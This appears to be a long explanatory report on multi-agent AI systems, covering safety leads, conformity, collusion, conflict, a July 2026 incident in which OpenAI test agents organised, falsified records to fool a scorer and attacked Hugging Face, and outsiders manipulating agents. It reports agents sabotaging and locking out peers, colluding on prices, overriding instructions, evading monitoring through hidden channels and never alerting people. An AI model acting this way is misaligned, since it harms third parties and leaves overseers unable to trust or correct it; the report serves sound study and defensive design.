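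Both studies also chose jobs that force a trade-off. In a real hospital, a good manager would tell whoever set the budget that it makes the safety goal impossible. Only the program was scored, so a warning like that would have earned no credit. The experiments show how teams behave when goals conflict, but not how often goals conflict in ordinary work. In the invented contracts job, most letters could meet every requirement at once, and the danger would lie mostly in the few supplier groups near the €5 million cap.

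Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models because they used Anthropic's harness. Parts of the problem also appear in other developers' models, since the lead agents that dropped witnesses' limitations ran on models from several developers. The evidence for the remedies is narrower, so a company that uses another model should treat a safety lead as a promising idea and compare its team with a single agent before release.

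### Instructions for a designer

1. Write down the requirements for the whole result before any agent divides the work, and include them in every assignment. They should come from the specification that people have approved.
2. Appoint one safety lead. Give it access to all the work and the authority to correct or hold any part, and don't let the orchestrator overrule it.
3. Tell the lead to test the assembled result itself. In Xie and colleagues' court cases, lead agents repeated a planted error in only 2.9% of rulings when they could check it against the record. But in a simulated conference, a second decision-maker that could read the original paper still followed the first one's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases.
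4. Keep assignments large enough to show their purpose. In one test by Ding, Zhai and colleagues, an orchestrator refused 15 of 80 hazardous tasks when it had to describe each as a single assignment, but only 5 when it could split them into tiny steps.
5. Make the harness send every objection to the lead and to a person, and keep a part on hold until someone has answered. Other agents should not be able to remove an objector from the discussion. This follows from what went wrong in the consultancy, but neither study tested it.
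6. Don't count a group chat or a colleague's approval as a safety check.

A lead agent needs more than a job title and a list of duties. When Xie and colleagues spelled out the duties of lead agents, the share that followed a poorly argued majority fell from 48% to 28%. But the same instructions made agents less likely to agree with a well-argued majority, so some of the improvement may have come from agents disagreeing more in general. Giving the lead specific tests to run avoids relying on how readily it disagrees.

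In the invented contracts job, the safety lead's assignment could read:

> You are responsible for the complete register and all 600 letters, whoever wrote each part. Read the specification first. When the workers have finished, read the letters themselves and do not rely on summaries. For each statement of fact in the template, find the record that shows it is true. Add up each owner's renewals and compare the total with the cap. You may correct or hold any letter, but you may not send letters or change the specification. Pass every objection from a worker to the head of procurement, with your answer.

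A lead following this assignment would look for a record of the price comparison, find none, and remove the sentence from the template and all 600 letters. But it could also confuse working days with calendar days, as the workers did, so the company would still need the lawyer's sample.

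## Copying, collusion and conflict among agents

A safety lead who checks only what a group of agents delivers can miss problems in how the agents affect each other while they work. Emergent behaviour here means a pattern in the group that nobody told the agents to produce and that tests of a single agent do not show.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which pairs of agents from a larger group repeatedly chose between two words and scored points when they matched. Single agents running Meta's model Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups running the model Qwen developed strong preferences between words that single agents chose about equally often. Testing only single agents would not have predicted either result.

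### Three ways a group can fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

- In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together.
- In conflict, agents have different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others.
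- In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when none of them makes a mistake. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the US rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. When the two shared a road, each followed its own rule correctly, but they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained versions failed in 2.

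Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing goals that clash with other people's interests.

### Copies that all make the same choice

Agents can also miscoordinate because they are too alike. In a harmless case from Anthropic's August 2026 study, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, each agent in a group had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have told each other about their problems.

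Similar choices do more damage when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other means of coordinating. To get their jobs through, the agents wrote programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Sending requests more often helps an agent if the others don't, but when they all do it, the queue clogs for everyone.

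Agents that reason identically make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose each of 20 agents has a 5% chance of making a certain mistake, so on average one agent makes it per job. If their mistakes are independent, six or more agents will make it in only about one job in 3,000. If they all reason identically, all 20 will make it in one job in 20. The average is the same in both cases, but a company that can easily cope with one bad result may not be able to cope with 20 at once.

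Correct reasoning can cause the same problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each agent one job to run on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A had recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as down. In the final round, nine agents had jobs left, server A could take six and server B could take two. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs finished is

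min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

The best split between A and B finishes eight jobs. With four of the five models, almost all the agents chose A once they saw a record of a job that had succeeded there. That finished six jobs and left B idle. If each agent had chosen A at random with a probability of 74%, the group would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

The researchers then gave the agents random numbers, without saying what the numbers were for.

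| Model | Jobs finished with no number | Same number for all nine agents | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The last two columns used the same prompts and differed only in how the researchers grouped the prompts, so the improvement came from differences between the agents within a group. Haiku's agents didn't use their numbers, and telling them that nine of them were waiting didn't help either. But when a rule assigned a server to every number, they followed it and finished about 7.5 jobs.

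### A thousand agents that came to agree

Agents can also become more alike by watching each other. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, published in Science Advances in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested ten models in groups of up to 1,000 agents. Each group started evenly split between two opinions, which were random letters because models strongly prefer words such as "yes" to words such as "no". At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' current opinions and chose which to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, no reward and no instruction to agree.

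For nearly all the models, one formula described how likely an agent was to choose the first opinion:

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. At β = 0, an agent is equally likely to choose either opinion.

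Suppose 60 of 100 agents support the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, the next agent chooses that opinion with a probability of 69%, which is more than its current share, so its lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, and the lead tends to shrink. The lead tends to grow only if β is above 1. For everyone to agree within a reasonable time, β has to be higher still, at about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

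For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew. The largest group that could reliably agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold for reliable agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The evidence for groups of 1,000 is limited, since the time GPT-4 Turbo needed to agree comes from a single run. All these models are also now old.

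Researchers disagree about why larger groups fail. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and found that agents follow a strong majority in a list of any length but have trouble noticing a narrow majority in a long one. De Marzo and colleagues had found that models handled simple counting tasks of different lengths about equally well, which suggests that counting ability alone doesn't explain the failure.

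The study shows that agents can settle an arbitrary question, such as which of two equally good file formats to use, without a leader. It doesn't show that they can choose the better of two unequal options, divide work or understand each other's aims. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that De Marzo told ScienceAlert the results show only "a basic ingredient". The study also doesn't establish whether agents organise themselves in a real system, though OpenAI's did in July 2026.

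Following the majority is harmful when the majority is wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up studies by members of the same team. In one, models that always judged line lengths correctly on their own began to give wrong answers after reading that a group had chosen the wrong line. In the other, groups of 50 agents often settled on positions that went against the models' own preferences or safety training. A few agents programmed never to change their position could win over the rest, and the group kept its new position after those agents had left.

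A designer can measure how much of this comes from contact between agents. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) had 25 agents with different personas discuss contested topics for ten rounds, then repeated each run with the same agents seeing only their own earlier replies. Opinions narrowed more in the groups than among the isolated agents, and ended up more extreme. In 53 runs, every agent that took a position ended on the same side. The models were small, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger ones, but the same comparison would work with any model.

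### Sellers that stop competing

Agreement among agents is a problem in markets, where they are supposed to compete. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game where all of them paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3, which economists call explicit collusion. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings, which economists call tacit collusion.

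*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes similar experiments in a market that shows how high prices can last without any agreement. Four sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If they compete, they charge about 1.33 and each earns 0.08 a round. If they all charge 2.05, each earns 0.20. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, a gain of 0.14. But if the others respond by returning to the competitive price, the seller earns 0.12 less in every later round than it did when everyone charged 2.05, which outweighs the gain after two rounds. A seller that expects this response has a reason to keep its price at 2.05.

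Lee ran the game for 200 rounds with small, cheap models that could not communicate. Sellers running Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made, those running a small Gemini model 72%, and those running a DeepSeek model 24%. Sellers running GPT-5 nano captured none, but customers didn't benefit, because these sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level.

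Simpler software has had similar effects in a real market. Starting in 2017, many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms. Hammond and colleagues report that profit margins rose by 28% in places with only two competing stations. According to research that Lee cites, margins rose only when both stations had adopted the software.

### Three agents, one program and three languages

Anthropic based its conflict experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three agents running the same model each had instructions to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

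Whichever model they ran on, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, disguised their own activity and in many runs locked each other out of the system. Anthropic grouped the runs by outcome into truce, where all the agents agreed on a resolution; force, where one agent shut the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; and runs that never settled.

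| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens of runs unresolved |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, in some runs by force and then a truce |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A truce in 98% of runs, in some cases after force |

The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. Both Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action faster.

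In many truces, the agents removed their harmful code, explained the misunderstanding and asked for a person to decide. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they settled the matter with a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, without asking the people who had given them their instructions. The agent using Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their own instructions.

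Only one language could win, so at least two agents had to fail at their task. The experiment shows how agents respond to instructions they can't all follow, but it doesn't measure how often they receive such instructions. The case still fits Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict, because all three agents could have avoided the damage by asking a person at the start.

### One agent per user, or one agent for everyone

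Most agents that serve different people have partly compatible goals. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios where several users wanted more of something than was available. In one arrangement, each user had an agent and the agents could message each other. In the other, a single agent served everyone.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
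|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows show the value of the finished work as a share of the best possible value. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one. In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user had a special request. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

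The separate agents failed in different ways in each setting. With the token budget, many never did anything, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so a designer who looked only at the total score would not notice that some users had lost their work.

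In the group orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the agent to read it before ordering. The order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the agent had read it and 19% to 36% of the time when it hadn't.

More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, agents on Opus 5 succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages, compared with 70% with them on the same runs. Agents without direct messages could still share information through patient notes.

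These results favour using a single agent where possible, but that agent has to see every user's request. Competing companies would be unlikely to accept that, and nobody can impose this arrangement on agents that happen to meet in a shared system. Paliskara and colleagues also chose scenarios where resources were scarce, so the gaps are weak evidence of how agents behave when there is enough for everyone.

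### Would different agents behave better?

Many of these experiments used copies of one model with nearly identical prompts, which may exaggerate the effects. Anthropic expects more varied behaviour from agents in real use, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to act much more alike than people would.

The objection is strongest for crowding, since Ezaki and colleagues reduced it just by giving agents different numbers. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) explains more generally that agents can easily make different choices without communicating if they differ enough or can randomise reliably.

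Some differences between agents also weaken collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that two sellers running the same model and planning for the long term charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one could see less of its rival's past prices. With five sellers it was 3%, although three sellers charged more than two did.

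But mixing models alone did little to reduce collusion. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices stayed 21% above the competitive level because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Lee found no overall difference in collusion between mixed-model and single-model markets, though a market with four different models was less collusive than the average single-model market.

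Mixing different models doesn't reliably remove shared errors, which is also true for reviewers and voting panels. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found this in hiring, peer review and programming teams. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found it in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak ones from the same company.

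This objection applies less to *Worse Together*, because its agents served users with different requests. It applies more to the migration experiment, which never mixed models within a run, so nobody knows whether a mixed group would fight less. But companies that build their own teams usually do run copies of one model, so the experiments are fairly realistic for them in this respect. In the invented contracts job, for example, 20 workers receive assignments from the same template.

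More variety isn't always better, as the two driving models showed. Agents need different instructions when they would otherwise crowd into the same place, but they have to share conventions wherever their actions must fit together.

### Warning signs and changes to the rules

| Pattern | What a designer would see | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding | One resource overloaded while another is idle, or a burst of near-identical requests | Assign places or times by agent number, and cap each agent's requests |
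| Conformity | Opinions converge although nobody has added evidence | Collect each agent's answer before it sees the others' |
| Collusion | Prices match or rise together when costs haven't changed | Keep bids sealed and limit access to rivals' prices |
| Conflict | Agents repeatedly undo each other's changes or remove each other's access | Give each shared item one owner, and have agents announce changes and stop for a person when they clash |
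| Failure to share | Some agents never act, or commit before reading their messages | Have one agent set priorities, and block commitments while messages are unread |

The evidence for these changes is uneven. Ezaki and colleagues tested assignment by number directly, and Paliskara and colleagues tested both remedies in the last row. A lead agent improved the use of the token budget at every team size. It didn't help with the group orders, where blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages worked better. In reruns of failed orders, Opus 5 honoured the request 73% of the time with this block, compared with 46% when nothing changed.

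*MPAC* (2026) describes a remedy for conflict, a protocol in which agents announce what they intend to edit. It has been tried only in a demonstration, where two agents planned changes to the same two files and the coordinator reported the overlap before either had started. One agent then made its changes, and the other adapted its work to them. Nobody has tried the protocol on agents with incompatible goals, such as those in the migration experiment.

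Instructions alone are enough in some cases but not others. Lee cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions not to collude. Written rules for the group orders helped only partly. At the clinic, clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from other callers raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%. Instructions seem to work best when they tell an agent exactly what to do. A designer who needs certainty should have the harness enforce the rule.

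In the invented contracts job, all 20 workers might start by searching the same company database for suppliers' owners. If the overloaded database rejected some of the searches, every worker might retry at once and keep it overloaded. The harness could prevent this by making each worker wait a different number of seconds before retrying. The company might also ask three cleaning firms for new quotes, and all three might use AI agents to set their prices. If the quotes came back identical to the penny, the head of procurement should ask for sealed bids and invite more firms rather than take the matching prices as proof of a fair market rate.

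## The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents organised themselves

People set up the groups described so far. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a security test and meant each to work alone. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

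METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, after reaching an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI gave its own explanation on the same day, in a technical report and a shorter article, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

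### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a hidden code as proof of success. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

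Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. According to OpenAI, the agents rarely gave up, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to join the message exchange.

Within hours, the agents had worked out the hidden codes without breaking into the software. They could have submitted these codes and passed, but they had read the research paper about the test and believed a scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but much of what the group did over the next few days, including most of the attack, was an attempt to understand or fool the one they expected.

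### A founder and a successor

The main group began late on 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Other agents had started a separate exchange five hours earlier, but it never became as popular.

About ten hours after the founder's first message, an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget arrived and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent them and let this agent take over the research. The successor noticed that many agents were duplicating each other's work and began to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments. Its share of all assignments in the group fell from about 20% at first to about 5% later, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that received an assignment often split it and passed parts to other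 agents.

METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to the successor, directly or through other agents. Because the sample was small, the share in the whole group could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Other agents, not the successor, led the attack on Hugging Face, dividing it into "lanes" and assigning agents to them.

### Rules the agents made for themselves

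The agents developed a few shared commands. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to end an activity. A shared item could also have an owner, the only agent that was supposed to change it.

In one case these rules worked much as a designer might hope. A file that a team relied on disappeared while its owner was not responding. Another member had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because the rules allowed only the owner to write the file. It looked for a precedent and found that an agent in a similar position had waited a while before acting. So it announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned, thanked the other agent for taking over and held back its own changes.

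Other cases went worse. One agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. Agents also overwrote each other's work despite a HOLD. Commands from peers could override an agent's own judgement. OpenAI describes an agent that had reasoned it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but dropped its objection and continued after another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline.

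Some customs spread because agents copied what they saw. One agent introduced a new way of sorting messages, but no others used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others adopted it. On 13 July, after an agent posted under another's name by mistake, some agents began including proof that they had written their messages. By the end of the day at least 19 were doing so, although an agent acted on one of these messages without checking the proof.

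### Recruiters and volunteers

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. An agent working alone would have had little reason to take that risk, since it could not use the result after its run ended, but in a group the other agents could.

The successor appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. Many volunteers thought they had already lost their chance of passing, because they had seen the hidden code and expected the scorer to notice. One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent by telling it that the information would "save hundreds", and the agent decided to go through with the experiment. Another agent's record ends right after a risky test that a peer had urged it to try. When it failed to report back, the other agents warned against repeating the test.

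Agents sometimes put their own tasks ahead of the group. One agent that had invented a type of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high. But METR saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing.

The group also spread mistakes. One agent noticed the interval between two waves of system restarts and used it to predict the next. It persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no restart came at the predicted time.

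### Why nearly all of them joined the attack

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. Early the next day it found a way to obtain data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in. Of 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

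The 90% figure excludes agents that never found the group, and probably most of those that looked at the messages and left, so it does not describe agents in general.

METR had a model read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list the reasons they gave for joining. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
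| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access to shared systems or login details | 66 |
| Exploring because there was an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or the division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software in the agent's task | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or the division of labour, so the hierarchy explains a limited part of the turnout. Most agents seem to have joined because they saw something that might help with a problem they all had.

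*Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents wanted to steal solutions, while METR puts more weight on curiosity about the scorer. In METR's figures, about 60 of the 100 agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records, but METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part on ethical grounds. Others ruled out only particular actions. One agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset through a compromised system. Another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed. A third avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using its stolen access.

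Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work, mainly to deceive the automatic scorer.

### No agent warned a person

METR searched all the records for agents that had considered alerting a person to the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six, and none of them acted on the idea. Some said reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to report, and no agent tried to find one. Some took their concerns to the group instead. For example, one agent noticed an exposed private key and called on the others to contain the problem.

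In July, some agents refused to take part or objected to their peers, and OpenAI reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data, but METR found none that alerted a person. This was partly because the agents had no user to talk to during the test. But it also fits the experiments on software and consultancy teams, in which agents noticed a problem and left it to others. OpenAI learned of the incident from a security alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.

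### Six days and about 1,300 records

Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol.

To test whether their data was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found it for 99, so they were probably not missing many participants. The data available on earlier visits was much less complete. OpenAI estimated that the first transcripts, about 285 of them, covered only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack.

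The analysis is less reliable than the data. GPT-5.6 Sol missed a large amount of material for one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. It had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they caught no case of this. Findings that rest on simple text searches, such as the number of messages, are therefore more reliable than findings about motives.

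OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the start of the message exchange in May. It did not let the investigators query the research model, and it could remove confidential information from their report. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) object that the company responsible chose the investigators and decided what they saw. METR accepted no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but it acknowledges that its wish for companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some drafting choices.

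### What OpenAI had missed

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier:

- On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. Others soon found such notes and began to reply.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using these messages and gaining internet access it should not have had.
- On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced unusual activity to agents on the security test that were exchanging messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
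- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased the messages, and restarted its security tests on 7 July. The agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company has since tightened its monitoring and the isolation of its agents.

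Erasing the messages did not undo what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents using an official collaboration tool. During training, some agents without that tool found other ways to communicate, and training reinforced this behaviour. Serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, became more common as one training run went on. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when the model applied its teamwork training to situations where it was supposed to work alone.

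### Was it a freak event?

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) argues that none of these is unusual. Developers build agents to persist, and large test sets often contain faulty tasks.

OpenAI's own timeline supports much of this reply, since it shows agents leaving each other messages two months earlier, during different tasks. METR adds that other companies' agents have exchanged similar messages. Smaller groups of this kind can probably form without the unlucky combination of circumstances that an attack by 700 agents may need.

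An experiment suggests that agents' tendency to collaborate depends heavily on training. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, recreated simplified versions of four steps in the incident with publicly available models. The hardest step to reproduce was an agent asking other agents for help, which became much more common when the researchers told the model that it had been trained to collaborate. Models also differed in how much attention they paid to their peers. In one task, GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents in 2% of runs, and its successor, GLM 5.3, in 92%.

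These results are consistent with OpenAI's explanation but don't confirm it. Each run had only one real agent, with software playing the others, and a line in the instructions is a crude substitute for training. The researchers also had to guess which messages the original agents had seen. If the explanation is right, developers who train models for teamwork should expect them to work together more often without being asked.

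### An organisation without a designer

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* summarizes its first finding as "They built an organization." That mostly fits the definition used here, except that people had not set the group's goal and the agents ignored the limits people had set.

Nobody designed the successor's role, the recruiters or the veto, so the incident is stronger evidence of self-organisation than the experiments in which agents only agreed on a letter. The July agents also produced their own coordinators within a day, whereas Cursor's first group of equal agents avoided difficult work when nobody was in charge.

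Several conditions made it easier for the agents to organise themselves, however. Nearly all of them were copies of the same model, which had learned to delegate and collaborate, and they were working on similar problems. METR suggests that this shared background let them understand very terse messages. The test also rewarded breaking into software, and some agents could run for days. In a later test, OpenAI found that giving agents the harness and instructions that its customers' agents get could reduce their tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary business agents would form such a group.

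METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. It thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have, and some experiments only made sense if other agents survived to read the results. But the group did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. Nobody has compared the group with the same agents working separately on an equal budget.

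*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of the same events and asks what such agents would do if people gave them a problem worth solving. Their days of sustained work are a promising sign, but a shared error can misdirect such work. In July, hundreds of agents accepted the same mistaken belief about the scorer, and better coordination only helped them pursue it further.

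The incident also has a practical lesson for teams that people design. In the invented contracts job, suppose a worker cannot read a damaged contract file. The worker's assignment allows it to stop after four hours and list what remains, so it can finish honestly without completing the task. An agent that counts as successful only if it produces all its letters has a reason to look for another way, and if it can leave a note where the other 19 workers will see it, they may join the search.

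## Limiting what agents can do and using human review well

Before a run starts, people can close off the places where workers could leave each other such notes. A limit enforced by the harness applies to every agent all the time, while a person can watch only a few agents at once, so it makes sense to restrict what the agents can do first and then spend human time on the remaining decisions.

### Six limits to fix before a run

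| Limit | How to choose it | In the invented contracts job |
|---|---|---|
| Data and tools | Start with none and add what a trial run shows the task needs | A worker reads its own folder, the owner table and the specification, and writes to one results folder |
| Communication | Allow the messages the plan requires | Workers write to the orchestrator and the safety lead |
| Spending and time | Measure a trial run and add a margin | 2.4 million tokens and four hours per worker, 30 million tokens for all workers |
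| Number of agents | Use the elapsed-time formula, then reduce the number if people can't check the output | 20 workers, which can't create others |
| Approval | List the actions that are expensive or impossible to undo | Sending letters, changing the specification |
| Stopping | Cover success, an empty budget, lack of progress and a broken limit | Every contract has an entry, four hours have passed, or the same file has failed three times |

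If a trial run used 40,000 tokens per contract, a worker with 30 contracts should need 1.2 million tokens, and all 20 workers 24 million. The company sets each worker's token limit at double its expected use, because one worker may well get unusually long contracts, but sets the combined limit only a quarter above the expected total. If all 20 workers use more than expected, the cause is probably a fault in the template they share, and a person should look at it before the agents use more tokens.

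Limits on communication between agents have to cover any place that one agent can write to and another can read, even if its designers built it for something else. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents used an internal service for managing software packages to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet, according to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

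Time limits matter because an agent that keeps trying has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that a few staff used internally. It failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. A time limit also cuts off legitimate work that is slow, so the workers' assignment lets them stop and list what remains.

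The right number of agents depends on the people overseeing them as well as on the task. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For agents, it would be the number one person can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. That number is smaller when the work is complex or a mistake would be serious.

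### What agents did for people with no authority over them

Written instructions are a weak way to limit what agents do. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 20 AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. Six agents ran around the clock, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a memory that lasted between conversations, an email account and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

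Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it. Other people could also write to the agents, which did most of what they were asked unless it looked obviously harmful. The last column of the table lists a suggested limit for each case. Shapira and colleagues didn't test these limits, though they propose one similar to the fifth.

| What the outsider did | What the agent did | Limit that could have helped |
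|---|---|---|
| Claimed to need a list of emails urgently | Handed over 124 email records, then the text of nine unrelated emails | Only the owner's account can search the mailbox |
| Asked for a whole email instead of the social security number in it | Sent the email with the number, after refusing to give the number alone | Software removes such numbers from outgoing text |
| Told two agents to reply to each other | Kept the conversation going for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens | A maximum number of messages |
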